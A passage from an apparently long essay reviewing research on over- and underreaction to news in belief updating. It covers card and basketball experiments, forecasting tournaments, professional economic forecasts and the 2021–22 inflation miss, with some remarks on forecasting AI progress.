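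Counting reversals doesn't solve the problem, because rational revisions need not be equally likely in both directions. If a retreat and a further advance were equally likely, the chance that forecasters would retreat after each of five surprises would be about 3%. If each revision had a 76% chance of being downward, as in the previous section's example, the chance would be 25%. A short record may not include the occasional large rise that makes up for these retreats.

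Adding forecasters to a study helps much less than adding surprises. If 200 people react to the same model release and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, their average is about as informative as that of two independent people. A researcher who treats them as 200 separate observations will report far more certainty than the data support.

Even a short record can be enough to detect extremely excessive movement. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that a rational forecaster who starts at 10% has at most a 5% chance of total movement above 1.64 before her question resolves. A forecaster who goes from 10% to 90%, back to 10% and up to 90% again has a movement of 1.92, which is good evidence from a single question that she is not updating rationally. Her movement would not show whether she overweighted each piece of news or forgot her reasons for the earlier forecast.

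## What experiments and forecasting tournaments show about reactions to news

In a laboratory, researchers set the strength of the news, so they know how far a participant should revise and can measure overreaction and underreaction without waiting for an outcome. Most of these experiments follow a design from the 1960s. The participant learns the contents of two bags of poker chips, sees one chip from a bag chosen at random, and estimates the probability that it came from each bag. Daniel Benjamin's 2019 survey, which covered 500 experimental treatments, found that people mostly revise too little. Yet studies of real forecasts often find that individuals revise too much, as Bordalo and colleagues did with economic surveys. Several recent experiments try to explain the difference.

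### Weak news and strong news

The strength of the news is one possible explanation. Augenblick and colleagues noticed that in the earlier single-draw experiments, the draw had always pointed to the right bag at least three times in five. They tested a much wider range of strengths with 500 online participants. A computer chose one of two card decks at random, one with more diamonds and the other with more spades by the same margin. Participants knew how many cards of each suit were in each deck, saw the suit of one card from the chosen deck, and estimated the probability that each deck had been chosen. If diamonds make up 51% of one deck and 49% of the other, seeing a diamond should raise a participant's probability for the first deck from 50% to 51%.

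Participants overreacted to cards that pointed to the right deck less than 3/5 of the time and underreacted to cards that did so at least 2/3 of the time. In between, neither error was consistent. Measuring strength as the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, the researchers fitted this curve to the answers:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

The curve implies the following answers for a participant who starts at 50%:

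| Correct answer | True likelihood ratio | Ratio as participants treated it | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.04 | 1.08 | 52% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 1.56 | 61% |
| 75% | 3 | 2.6 | 72% |
| 90% | 9 | 5.0 | 83% |
| 95% | 19 | 7.4 | 88% |

The average participant's exponent c, from the first section, was about 1.9 for the weakest news in the table and about 0.7 for the strongest. A follow-up with 500 new participants gave the same pattern. Each of them started from 1/2 in some rounds and from 1/3 or 1/4 in others.

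Overreaction to weak news causes an error of only a point here, but it matters more when weak news keeps arriving. A hundred cards from the 51% deck would typically move a Bayesian from 50% to around 40% or 60%. Someone who gave each card nearly double weight would typically reach 32% or 68%.

Augenblick and colleagues' explanation is that people know which way a piece of news points but not how strong it is. A participant who sees a diamond knows that it favors the deck with more diamonds, but she can only roughly estimate how strongly. Knowing this, she shades her estimate toward the strength she expects of news in general, so she overreacts to news weaker than this middling value and underreacts to stronger news. The less she shades, the closer the exponent, here 0.76, is to 1. In their model it equals the variance of true (log) strengths divided by the sum of that variance and the variance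 of her estimation errors. An exponent of 1 would mean perfect estimates, and 0 would mean reacting equally strongly to all news.

Some of the data fit this account. The pattern was stronger among participants whose answers were more erratic, who scored lower on a reasoning test or who said they were less certain, and it weakened with practice. But the account applies only when people know the direction of the news. If a laboratory delays a model, for example, the reason could be either technical trouble or caution. For news of this kind, the researchers predict that people will generally underreact, because their estimates are pulled toward no change.

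The theory also doesn't predict where the switch from overreaction to underreaction will occur in a new field. In the card task, it came at a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. In a second experiment, on basketball, the fitted curve switches at about 1.24. So we can't tell from these experiments whether a forecaster will overreact or underreact to an AI result with a likelihood ratio of 1.5.

In the basketball experiment, 500 American NBA fans read about a game situation, such as a one-point lead with 2 minutes 40 seconds left in a quarter, and learned each team's chance of winning. They then learned whether the next shot went in and gave a new probability. The researchers compared these answers with those of a calculator built from past games. The fans knew that a basket in the first quarter changes a team's chances less than one in the fourth, but they underestimated the difference. They gave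 first-quarter events about 1.6 times the correct weight and fourth-quarter events less than two-thirds of it.

Betting markets show a similar pattern. Augenblick and colleagues examined about 260,000 sporting events on the exchange Betfair. They used the excess-movement test because nobody knows the correct probability at each moment of a real game. In all five sports, prices moved too much early in games, when news is weak, and too little later. For basketball, the switch came around the end of the third quarter, close to when it came for the fans. Prices of options on the S&P 500 stock index, which are bets on the index's level at a fixed date, moved too much until about ten trading days before that date and then too little.

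Noise could explain some of the excess movement at the start, because it adds to measured movement at every step. It cannot explain the shortfall near the end, so the market evidence is firmer for underreaction to strong news than for overreaction to weak news.

### Inferring a cause and forecasting an outcome

How people react to news also depends on the form of the question. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2024) told participants about a firm that might be good or bad. A good firm's stock price grew by 100 a month on average and a bad firm's by 0. After seeing one month's growth, participants gave the probability that the firm was good in one part of the experiment and forecast the next month's growth in another. The forecast should equal the probability in percent, because someone who thinks the firm is 70% likely to be good should expect growth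 of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70.

In practice, the same people made opposite errors:

| Task | Answers that underreacted | Answers that overreacted |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring whether the firm is good | 61% | 24% |
| Forecasting next month's growth | 40% | 54% |

Shortcuts explain much of the gap. Participants left their starting probability unchanged in 30% of answers when inferring, but in only 22% when forecasting. Another 20% of forecasts were exactly 100 or 0, as if the participant were certain about the firm, and 12% repeated the growth figure the participant had just seen.

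Difficulty with the arithmetic does not seem to cause the gap, which hardly changed when Fan and colleagues showed participants their own probabilities while they made the forecasts. Participants apparently picked whichever number on the screen most resembled the answer instead of deriving their forecasts from their beliefs about the firm. When the researchers made the inference question resemble those numbers more closely, participants used the same shortcuts there. Fewer participants overreacted when asked about growth in an earlier month instead of a later one, so part of the overreaction seems specific to predicting the future.

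If experts behave this way, an AI forecaster could underweight evidence that progress has sped up and also extrapolate too far from the latest benchmark score. A survey that asked about only one of these errors would miss the other.

Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, attribute both overreaction and underreaction to limited attention. In their model, the strength of news depends on several features. For each feature, people start from a value they remember from similar problems and adjust only partway to the actual value. People who neglect a single feature show the familiar pattern of overreacting to weak news and underreacting to strong news, but they can overreact to both when they neglect several features.

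In the version of their experiments presented as Bastianello and Imas (2025), *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*, participants forecast a firm's profits after an unexpected rise or fall. The researchers estimated that forecasters started from a persistence (the share of the change that remains a month later) of 0.9 and moved only 40% of the way to the true figure. If the true persistence is 0.1, such a forecaster acts as if it were 0.58. If she reads the size of the change correctly, and leaving aside what it reveals about the firm's long-run average, she should raise next month's forecast by 10 after a rise of 100, but she raises it by 58. After a rise of 200, she should raise it by 20, but she raises it by 116. Her excess doubles, so stronger news produces a larger overreaction here. Stock analysts also seem to depart from the weak-and-strong pattern when news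 is very large, as the next section describes.

Drawing attention to persistence made participants more sensitive to it but less sensitive to the size of the change. Warning forecasters about one neglected feature may therefore make them worse at judging another.

### Surprising news

A forecaster who has just made a bad miss faces news that contradicts her old view. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, created this situation with colored balls and bags, where some bags were more likely than others from the start. Participants underreacted to balls that supported the more likely bag and overreacted to balls that pointed to an unlikely one.

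They also overreacted when there were more possibilities to consider. People generally underreacted with two equally likely bags, but most overreacted with three, and the overreaction kept growing up to eleven bags. Ba and colleagues propose that people concentrate on the possibility that the news most strongly suggests and neglect those in between.

Suppose an asset is equally likely to be one of five types, whose prices rise in 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 70% of periods. After one rise, the probability that it is the best type should increase only from 20% to 28%, and the expected chance of another rise from 50% to 54%. An investor who thinks mainly about the best type will put that chance much higher. Forecasting the year of an event, with dozens of possibilities, is more like this problem than like the choice between two bags.

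News can also be surprising in another sense, because it was improbable whatever the truth. Noor and Yang's theory covers this case. In Noor and Yang (2026), *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust*, the forecaster follows Bayes' rule but suspects that her source may not work as described. Take a report like the laboratory result in the first section, with a 60% chance of appearing if a claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false, which should move a fully trusting forecaster from 10% to 25%. But suppose she gives a 10% chance to some other process having produced the report, one that would do so a tenth of the time whether the claim is true or false. She then averages the two explanations, weighting each by its probability:

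- if the claim is true, the chance of the report is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 10% = 55%
- if the claim is false, the chance of the report is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 10% = 19%

The ratio is 2.9, and she raises her probability to 24%. If the source would produce such a report only 6% of the time when the hypothesis is true and 2% when it is false, she reaches 20%. With 0.6% and 0.2%, she reaches only 13%. The stated likelihood ratio is 3 in every case, but the rarer the report, the more likely it is that something else produced it. Noor and Yang cite an experiment by Saeed (2026) in which people also updated less on average when the news was rarer, with the starting probability and the likelihood ratio held fixed.

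A forecaster can also overreact to a rare report, moving more than its stated likelihood ratio warrants, if she suspects that it may have come from an alternative process that would produce it only when the claim is true. Noor and Yang prove that someone in their model can underreact to surprises in every setting, but no one can overreact in every setting. Underreaction is possible in every setting because an alternative process that reveals nothing weakens any evidence. An alternative strengthens evidence only if it favors the same possibilities in the same pattern, but more sharply, and no fixed alternative can do this for every possible piece of evidence.

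The proof assumes at least four possible states of the world and a forecaster whose alternative explanation and initial trust stay the same across settings. With only two states and news that always points the same way, the forecaster can overreact every time. Even so, the result suggests that distrust of sources could excuse experts who generally underreact to surprises, but would be a poor excuse for experts who generally overcorrect.

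Distrust may also explain some of the underreaction in laboratory experiments. Noor and Yang report that in an experiment by Hu (2026), 95% of participants behaved as though they did not fully trust the description of the evidence. If people suspect that the experimenter is hiding something, updating less than the stated odds imply may not be a mistake.

### Evidence that proves false

Experiments on retractions come closest to testing hysteresis, because participants learn that the original evidence was worthless. Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) found in *Learning From False Stories* that false numbers had little or no effect on beliefs once participants learned they were false, but false stories still had a substantial effect. Similarly, a vivid account of an AI incident could keep influencing a forecaster after it proves wrong, while a mistaken benchmark score might not.

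Other results differ on whether people generally underweight a reversal. According to Augenblick and colleagues, an experiment by Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis (2022) found that people underreacted to strong evidence and underreacted even more when the experimenters retracted it. The forecaster in the first section's example follows this pattern, rising from 10% to 25% and returning only to 16%. However, Kieren, Müller-Dethard and Weber (2022) found that people overreacted to evidence that contradicted what they had seen before. The laboratory evidence for hysteresis is therefore fairly good for false stories and mixed for evidence in general.

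### How accurate forecasters revise

Forecasting tournaments test people on real events over months. The Good Judgment Project won a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, analyzed forecasts by 515 of its participants on 481 geopolitical questions, such as whether a head of state would leave office by a given date. The median question was open for 81 days, and forecasters could revise at any time.

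The average forecaster made two forecasts per question, the original and one revision that changed the probability by 20 points. Superforecasters made about five and changed the probability by 11 points per revision. Atanasov and colleagues measured each person's habits on half of her questions and her accuracy on the other half, so that a lucky set of questions could not affect both. They used the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is twice the square of the probability given to the wrong answer. A perfect forecast scores 0 and a 50% forecast scores 0.5.

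A typical untrained forecaster scored 0.36. Among otherwise similar people, the model predicted a score of 0.33 for someone whose revisions averaged 10 points and 0.39 for someone whose revisions averaged 31. Revising often had an effect of about the same size. People who often re-entered their old forecast unchanged did slightly worse.

Atanasov and colleagues tested whether forecasters revise too much or too little by recalculating everyone's forecasts as if each revision had been up to 30% smaller or larger. A move from 25% to 45%, for example, became a move to 39% or 51%. The actual revisions were nearly optimal. Making them 20–30% larger would have improved the average final score by about 0.3%, which suggests very slight underreaction, if anything.

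Forecasters who make small revisions tend to be more accurate, mostly because their first forecasts are closer to the truth and need less correction. Forecasters who revise often start no better than others, but their final forecasts are more accurate. Forecasters who want to improve should therefore work on their first estimates and check the news more often, rather than deliberately make smaller revisions.

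Training had a similar effect. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the participants to an hour of instruction on base rates (how often similar events have happened before), combining information and updating forecasts. They reported in Scientific American that trained forecasters revised more often, in smaller steps, and were more accurate. The experiment shows that the training worked, but not that the smaller steps caused the improvement, since forecasters who start from a good base rate also need smaller corrections.

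These habits are stable. A person's average revision size on one half of the questions correlated at 0.79 with their average on the other half, slightly higher than the 0.75 for accuracy. Atanasov and colleagues suggest using revision patterns to identify good forecasters on questions that won't resolve for many years, including questions about disruptive technologies. That could help with AGI forecasts, but the evidence comes from questions lasting a few months. A good forecaster should make a large revision after a result with a likelihood ratio of 27, so favoring forecasters who make small revisions would lead us to trust the wrong person.

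### What laboratory tasks leave out

Most participants in these experiments were not experts. Practice reduced the weak-and-strong pattern in the card experiments, but each participant saw only 12 or 15 cards in the main task. Evidence from betting and options markets suggests that experience and financial stakes do not remove the error. Still, card players differ greatly from AI researchers, who know their subject well and rarely find out whether their long-range forecasts were right.

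Averages also hide differences between people. *Belief Bias Identification* (Gonzalez-Fernandez, 2024) estimated a range of updating errors for each participant in an experiment. The most common was the hot-hand fallacy, the belief that a streak is likely to continue. Participants differed widely, and most of the errors averaged out across the group. A panel of experts could therefore give a reasonable median while many of its members overcorrect or update too little.

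Laboratory answers are also private, so a participant who earns a bonus for accuracy loses nothing by changing her mind. A public forecaster may look foolish if she reverses herself, which could explain the gradual revisions that Nordhaus and Durlauf found. She may also exaggerate a change to show that she has learned from a miss. Tournaments come closer to real conditions, because the Good Judgment Project published a leaderboard of its 50 most accurate forecasters in each group. But the leaderboard rewarded only accuracy, so participants had little reason to appear consistent.

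Doubt about one's own model is harder to study with card experiments, because participants know what the decks contain and no card can show that they were wrong about it. When a real forecast turns out wrong, the forecaster must decide whether she was unlucky or had the wrong model.

Suppose a forecaster gives 80% weight to one model of AI progress and 20% to another. A certain breakthrough has a 10% chance under the first model and a 50% chance under the second, so her forecast is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%. If the breakthrough happens, she should use Bayes' rule to cut the first model's weight to 0.08/0.18, or 44%. Her forecast for a similar breakthrough next year should then be 32%. An observer who assumed she used only the first model would call this an overcorrection, although the evidence warrants it. The design of the card experiments rules out this kind of revision, so they can't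 show how well people make it.

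## Economic forecasts after surprises

Unlike most participants in the laboratory experiments, professional economic forecasters are experts who publish their forecasts and usually learn within a year or two whether they were right. Their records go back to the 1960s, so researchers can study thousands of revisions after surprises of many sizes.

### How individuals can overreact while their consensus underreacts

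Bordalo and colleagues ran the error-on-revision regression on 22 series of forecasts about the US economy, mostly three quarters ahead. The forecasts came from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, whose panelists are anonymous, and Blue Chip, which names its panelists. For individual forecasters, the coefficient was negative, a sign of overreaction, in 14 of the 22 series, and 8 of those results were significant at the 5% level. For the consensus forecast, it was positive, a sign of underreaction, in 17 series, and 9 of those results were significant.

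| Forecast | Individual coefficient | Consensus coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal GDP growth | −0.22 | +0.56 |
| Industrial production | −0.16 | +0.71 |
| Unemployment rate | +0.34 | +0.82 |
| Ten-year Treasury interest rate | −0.19 | −0.02 |
| Federal government spending | −0.59 | −0.43 |

Opposite signs in the same row are possible because each forecaster reacts only to her own information. Suppose growth next year will be 1 point higher than everyone had forecast, and each forecaster gets her own reading of the change. The readings are right on average but so noisy that a rational forecaster would raise her forecast by only 0.4 of her reading. Instead, every forecaster raises hers by 0.6 of her reading.

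For example, a forecaster might raise her forecast by 0.6 points after her reading shows a rise of 1 point. When individual readings show a 1-point rise, the true rise averages 0.4 points, so her revision is 0.2 too large. Her coefficient, the forecast error (actual minus forecast) divided by the revision, is −0.2/0.6, or −0.33. The noise in individual readings cancels out in the consensus, so if the average reading is 1 point, the true rise is also 1 point. The consensus rises by only 0.6, which is 0.4 too little, so its coefficient is 0.4/0.6, or +0.67.

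The individuals' overreaction makes their consensus more accurate. If each had moved by the correct 0.4, the consensus would have been 0.6 points too low instead of 0.4 points. In this example, overreaction raises the typical individual's squared error by about a sixth but cuts the consensus's squared error by more than half.

The example depends on forecasters having different information. If they had all shared a single noisy reading, the noise would not have canceled, and the consensus would have overreacted as much as its members, with a coefficient of −0.33. Real forecasters do seem to have different information. In about 75% of the quarters that Bordalo and colleagues studied, fewer than 80% of panelists moved their real GDP forecasts in the same direction. Bordalo and colleagues think the consensus shows little underreaction in forecasts of long-term interest rates because market prices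 give everyone much of the same information. AI forecasters who all respond to the same model release may be closer to this case than to GDP.

### How large the overreaction is

Bordalo and colleagues estimate that individuals react to news about 50% more strongly than they should. They explain this with a theory called diagnostic expectations, in which people overestimate the probability of outcomes that the news has made more likely, even if those outcomes are still unlikely. For a yes-or-no claim, a 50% overreaction corresponds to c = 1.5 in the first section, where the forecaster reached 37% instead of 25%.

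The theory predicts weaker overreaction in series whose changes last a long time, because large revisions are then more often justified. The data fit this prediction, with a correlation of 0.49 between a series' persistence and its individual coefficient. The theory fits unemployment and short-term interest rates less well, since individuals underreacted in those series. Bordalo and colleagues found overreaction there too once they accounted for how these series tend to keep moving for a while and then turn back.

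The 50% estimate is less certain than the direction of the error. One of the three estimation methods works backward from the individual coefficients and gives an average overreaction of 42%. That average includes an estimate of 546% for federal government spending, with a confidence interval from below zero to more than 2,700%. The other 21 series average about 15%. Another method matches the typical size of errors and revisions and gives 59%, but it does not allow any series to show underreaction. The third assumes the same overreaction in every series and gives 50%.

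### Reputation and other explanations

Forecasters may have reasons to publish numbers that differ from their beliefs. A contest that only the most accurate forecaster wins rewards people for standing out, because someone who repeats the consensus will rarely win alone. A forecaster in such a contest would put extra weight on her private information, so her revisions would look like overreactions.

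If the contest explanation were the main one, named forecasters should overreact more than anonymous ones, but they don't. For the ten-year Treasury rate, the individual coefficient is −0.19 in the anonymous survey and −0.18 in the named one. For top-rated corporate bonds, it is −0.22 in the anonymous survey and −0.14 in the named one. This is good evidence against the contest explanation but doesn't rule it out, because anonymous panelists may submit the same forecasts they give their clients.

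The opposite motive is fear of being wrong alone, which keeps forecasters close to the consensus. This produces underreaction, so it cannot explain the negative coefficients. When Bordalo and colleagues adjusted for each forecaster's distance from the previous consensus, the individual coefficients often became more negative.

Overconfidence is harder to separate from diagnostic expectations. Overconfident forecasters believe their private information is more precise than it is, so they overreact to it and give public information too little weight. This would produce the usual pattern, in which individuals overreact and the consensus underreacts. It would not make the consensus overreact, as it appears to do for federal spending and for analysts' long-term forecasts of company earnings. The federal spending result is not strong, because a consensus coefficient that far from zero would arise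 by chance about 6% of the time.

*Overreaction Through Expectation Smoothing* (Bürgi and Ortiz, 2022) offers an explanation of overreaction that doesn't involve misreading the news. The Survey of Professional Forecasters requires each panelist's quarterly forecasts to be consistent with her forecast for the year. Suppose a forecaster expects 2% growth in every quarter and the first quarter comes in at 3%. She wants to keep her annual forecast at 2%, perhaps because she has built a story for her clients around it, so she cuts her fourth-quarter forecast to 1%. When she later reconsiders the whole year, she has no reason to expect a weak fourth quarter and raises that forecast again. Her fourth-quarter forecasts show a large revision and then a reversal, although her view of the year hardly changed in response to the news.

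Real GDP forecasts show the reversals that this account predicts. A typical forecaster who raised a forecast for a given quarter by 1 point lowered it by 0.2 to 0.4 points at the next survey. But when the consensus forecast rose by 1 point, it usually rose by nearly 0.4 points more. Bürgi and Ortiz also found that when government statisticians revised past GDP upward, forecasters raised their forecasts for the current quarter and lowered those for three quarters ahead.

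Bürgi and Ortiz, whose model includes both smoothing and diagnostic expectations, attribute 40–80% of the measured overreaction to smoothing, depending on the measure. The direct evidence is weaker than that range suggests. Across all the variables they pooled, a 1-point increase in the current-quarter forecast was associated with a decrease of only about 0.02 points in the distant-quarter forecast, holding revisions for the quarters in between fixed. Smoothing still matters for anyone who publishes a headline number. A forecaster who wants to keep her AGI date steady could respond to a fast year by assuming slower progress later, which would make her forecasts for the intermediate years swing for no good reason.

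### Too little at first, too much later

A single regression coefficient can't show how forecasters' reactions change over time. In *Imperfect Macroeconomic Expectations*, Angeletos, Huo and Sastry (2020) traced how the median forecasts of unemployment and inflation three quarters ahead changed in the quarters after large shocks to the US economy between 1968 and 2017. When a shock pushed unemployment up, the forecasts were at first too low and later too high. Unemployment peaked about three quarters after the shock and was back to normal after about twelve, but forecasters kept expecting the effects to last.

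The forecast errors changed sign about four quarters after an unemployment shock and about six quarters after an inflation shock. Panelists made each forecast three quarters before the outcome, so they began to overshoot about one quarter after the unemployment shock and about three quarters after the inflation shock.

Angeletos and colleagues explain the pattern by combining slow learning with a belief that shocks last longer than they do. Suppose a shock to unemployment loses a fifth of its remaining effect each quarter, but forecasters think it loses only a tenth. After three quarters, 51% of the original effect remains, but a forecaster who has fully recognized the shock expects 73%. Early on, the average forecaster may have recognized only 40% of the shock, so she expects 0.4 × 73%, or 29%, which is too low. Once she has recognized more than about 70% of it, her forecasts become too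 high.

The result held in the Blue Chip survey, in data since 1984, and after other kinds of shock, including jumps in the price of oil. The inflation result depends more on the method, and one simpler way of identifying the shocks gave only very weak evidence of overshooting. Angeletos and colleagues also point out that the error-on-revision regression puts most of its weight on the early quarters, so a positive coefficient for the consensus forecast doesn't rule out later overshooting.

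A single habit might produce both phases. *Explaining the Macroeconomic Inertia Puzzle* (Cai, 2025) studied forecasts of US output after news about oil supply and found that the average forecaster expects the future to look too much like the current reading. If a shock's effect builds up for several quarters and then fades, such a forecaster underestimates the effect while it builds and overestimates it while it fades. This is a form of anchoring on the latest data point rather than on the forecaster's own previous forecast.

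Cai adds that mistaken beliefs can slow their own correction. If people mistake a temporary rise in income for a lasting one, they spend more, which raises everyone's income and seems to confirm their belief. Forecasts can be partly self-fulfilling in this way only if they influence the outcome, as economic forecasts do, unlike weather forecasts.

Forecasters also differ greatly in how quickly they correct themselves. Kelly and colleagues found that about 70% of individuals overreacted, both among the economists in the Survey of Professional Forecasters and among stock analysts. About a quarter of the economists overreacted and had made no correction two quarters later, while a similar share had corrected fully. Two people with the same initial overreaction often corrected it at very different speeds, so a forecaster's first reaction to a surprise is a poor guide to how long she will take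 to recover from it. These differences conflict with the standard form of diagnostic expectations, which implies that everyone corrects an overreaction completely within one period.

### Ordinary news and very large news

Whether forecasters underreact or overreact also depends on the size of the news. *Expectations Formation with Fat-tailed Processes* (Larsen-Hallock, Rej and Thesmar, 2022) examined 63,601 consensus analyst forecasts of company sales growth. After small and moderate revisions, analysts had underreacted, so sales growth tended to surprise them again in the direction of the revision. After very large revisions, up or down, they had overreacted. The pattern appeared in the United States, in other countries and in most industries.

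Larsen-Hallock and colleagues suggest that analysts apply the same simple rule to ordinary and extreme changes in sales growth. Ordinary changes tend to last, but extreme ones usually come from temporary events. Suppose 60% of a typical 5-point surprise carries over to the next year, but only 10% of a 50-point surprise does. An analyst who always assumes 50% will raise her forecast by 2.5 points after the ordinary surprise, when 3 would be right, and by 25 points after the extreme one, when 5 would be right. Her rule is a reasonable compromise over all the data, but it makes her underreact to ordinary surprises and overreact to extreme ones.

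This may be consistent with the laboratory pattern, in which people overreact to weak news and underreact to strong news, even though it looks like the reverse. Strength in the card experiments meant the likelihood ratio, while Larsen-Hallock and colleagues measured the size of the revision. A very large jump in sales may be weak evidence about a company's long-run growth, because such jumps seldom last. Analysts who overreact to it would be making the same mistake as people who overreact to a card from the 51% deck. Their overreaction would also fit Bastianello and Imas's account, in which people pay too little attention to how long a change will last.

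This reconciliation is plausible but unproven. Larsen-Hallock and colleagues did not measure the likelihood ratio of each piece of sales news. They also used consensus figures, which makes the underreaction to moderate news ambiguous, since averaging can produce underreaction even among rational analysts. The overreaction to extreme news is harder to dismiss, because averaging the forecasts of people with different information pushes toward underreaction. Stock prices give it some independent support, since moderate past returns tended to continue and extreme ones tended to reverse.

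### Experiences that outlast the news

Evidence of hysteresis comes mainly from inflation, because people of different ages have lived through very different amounts of it. *Learning from Inflation Experiences* (Malmendier and Nagel, 2012) used 57 years of answers to a University of Michigan survey of American consumers. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, people under 40 expected inflation several percentage points higher than people over 60 did. Younger people had spent most of their adult lives in a period of high inflation, while older people also remembered the stable prices of the 1950s and 1960s. The gap faded slowly, and traces lasted until the 1990s.

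In Malmendier and Nagel's model, people learn from the inflation of their own lifetimes, with more weight on recent years, and younger people react more strongly to surprises. The model tracks both average inflation and how long its changes last, but a simplified version that tracks only the average shows the effect. In that version, people move their estimate by a fraction of each surprise, equal to a constant divided by their age. If the constant is 3 and age is measured in quarters, the fraction is 3/120 for a 30-year-old and 3/240 for a 60-year-old. A quarter in which inflation is 8 points above their estimates raises the younger person's estimate by 0.2 points and the older person's by 0.1. Several years of such quarters open a wide gap between their estimates, which takes many years of low inflation to close.

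Malmendier and Nagel compared people of different ages at the same date, which removed the effect of anything that influenced everyone, such as the news or published forecasts. This does not quite establish hysteresis in the strict sense, which requires that the people being compared have the same evidence. A 25-year-old in 1980 could have looked up inflation in the 1950s, but few would have.

Central bankers are a better test because they do know the history. Malmendier, Nagel and Yan (2020), in *The Making of Hawks and Doves*, studied members of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. All members receive the same data and the same staff forecast. Yet in their own inflation forecasts, they gave at least 37% weight to the forecast that their lifetime experience alone would imply.

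In 2014, the committee included Charles Plosser, who was known for worrying about inflation, and Narayana Kocherlakota, who favored more stimulus. Inflation had averaged 3.8% during Plosser's adult life and 2.5% during Kocherlakota's. If their experience-based forecasts differed by the same 1.3 points, a 37% weight on those forecasts would put their stated forecasts about half a point apart.

Members' experience-based forecasts also predicted their votes and speeches. Malmendier and colleagues found that, in votes from 1951 to 2014, a member whose experience-based forecast was one standard deviation above those of other members at the same meeting was about a third more likely than usual to dissent for tighter policy and about a third less likely to dissent for looser policy. Members with higher experience-based forecasts also gave speeches with a more anti-inflation tone. The researchers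 roughly calculated that a committee relying only on the staff forecast would have set interest rates 0.5 to 1 percentage point lower in the 2000s.

Votes and speeches could reflect a stronger dislike of inflation rather than a higher forecast of it. A committee member who lived through the 1970s might think 4% inflation is more harmful than her colleagues do, but no more likely. The submitted forecasts are therefore the most useful part of the study for judging hysteresis, although they begin only in 1992. Earlier work by Christina and David Romer found that the committee's departures from the staff forecast made its forecasts less accurate, which suggests that members' experience was misleading them.

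The effect depends on people having had different experiences. Malmendier and colleagues looked for a similar effect of past unemployment and found almost none, because 20 years of unemployment data lead to similar conclusions as 40 years. Among AI forecasters, the equivalent of age might be whether someone's formative years in the field were a period of disappointment or of rapid progress.

A surprise can also change the spread of a forecast without changing its center. In *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs*, Angelini (2026) used prices on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on events, to infer the probabilities that traders gave to different values of monthly inflation before each official release. After a release 0.1 points above the consensus of economists polled by Reuters, the probability traders gave to inflation above 0.3% the next month was about 4.7 percentage points higher, even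 with the new consensus held fixed. Their mean forecast moved no further from the new consensus than it otherwise would have.

The higher tail probabilities after surprises were informative. Angelini checked forecasts made one hour before 40 releases of headline inflation, 13 of which turned out to be above 0.4%. The mean forecast was above that level for 8 of the 13, with no false alarms. Predicting inflation above 0.4% whenever traders gave it at least a 50% chance caught 10, with one false alarm. The traders' clearest mistakes were in the third of cases where they saw the least risk a week ahead. They put the chance of inflation above 0.4% at almost zero in those 25 cases, but it happened in 5. The study therefore shows that the reaction to recent news was at least partly warranted, rather than purely an overcorrection. It follows that reaction only to the next release, so it does not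 show that a surprise still matters years later.

### The inflation miss of 2021–22

US inflation rose sharply in 2021 after decades at low levels, and the consensus was slow to follow. In the Philadelphia Fed's *First Quarter 2021 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2021), panelists raised their forecast of consumer price inflation for the current quarter from 2.0% to 2.5% and changed their forecasts for later quarters little or not at all. They made larger revisions in each of the next four surveys:

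| Survey | Forecast for that quarter, three months earlier | New forecast for the same quarter |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter 2021 | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Second quarter 2021 | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Third quarter 2021 | 2.6% | 5.2% |
| Fourth quarter 2021 | 2.6% | 4.6% |
| First quarter 2022 | 3.0% | 5.5% |

Panelists accepted the latest data but expected inflation to fall back almost at once. In the third quarter of 2021, for example, they put current inflation at 5.2% and the next quarter's at 2.6%. They also kept raising their forecasts for the same quarter. In the Philadelphia Fed's *Second Quarter 2021 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2021), they raised their forecasts for every later quarter, and three months later they raised the third-quarter forecast by another 2.6 points.

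In NABE (2021), a May survey by the National Association for Business Economics, 49 forecasters also expected inflation to moderate by the end of the year. The 77 economists in the June survey described in *U.S. inflation expectations build in June survey of economists* (Rockeman and Yoo, 2021) expected the annual rate to peak at 4.3% that quarter. It reached about 9% a year later. Early in 2022, according to MNI's *Forecasters Increase Inflation Views* (2022), the Philadelphia Fed's panelists still expected inflation to end the year at 3.8%. The annual rate that December was 6.5%.

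These errors fit a consensus that underreacts, the opposite of the habit Cai describes. Forecasters who extrapolated the current reading would have done much better in 2021. The panelists apparently relied on the previous three decades, when bursts of inflation had faded quickly, and that was a reasonable prior. Some of their later error came from events they could not have known about, because Russia invaded Ukraine after the early 2022 survey and energy and food prices jumped. The five consecutive misses also amount to far fewer than five independent tests, because the same shortages and spending contributed to several of them.

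Forecasters barely changed their long-range inflation forecasts, and in early 2022 they even slightly lowered their forecast of average inflation over the next ten years, to 2.5%. That is reasonable for a forecaster who thinks a shock is temporary, so their mistake was in judging how many quarters the shock would last.

Ordinary Americans raised their inflation forecasts sooner. In the New York Fed's consumer survey, expected inflation jumped from about 3% to above 5% in the spring of 2021 and later reached 7%. Older people reacted faster and more strongly than younger ones, whereas Malmendier and Nagel's model implies that the young should react most. The new inflation may have had more effect on older people because it reminded them of the 1970s. If so, a shock can have little effect on forecasts for decades and then affect them again when something similar happens. A model in which memory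 fades steadily would not capture this.

### The recession that economists expected in 2023

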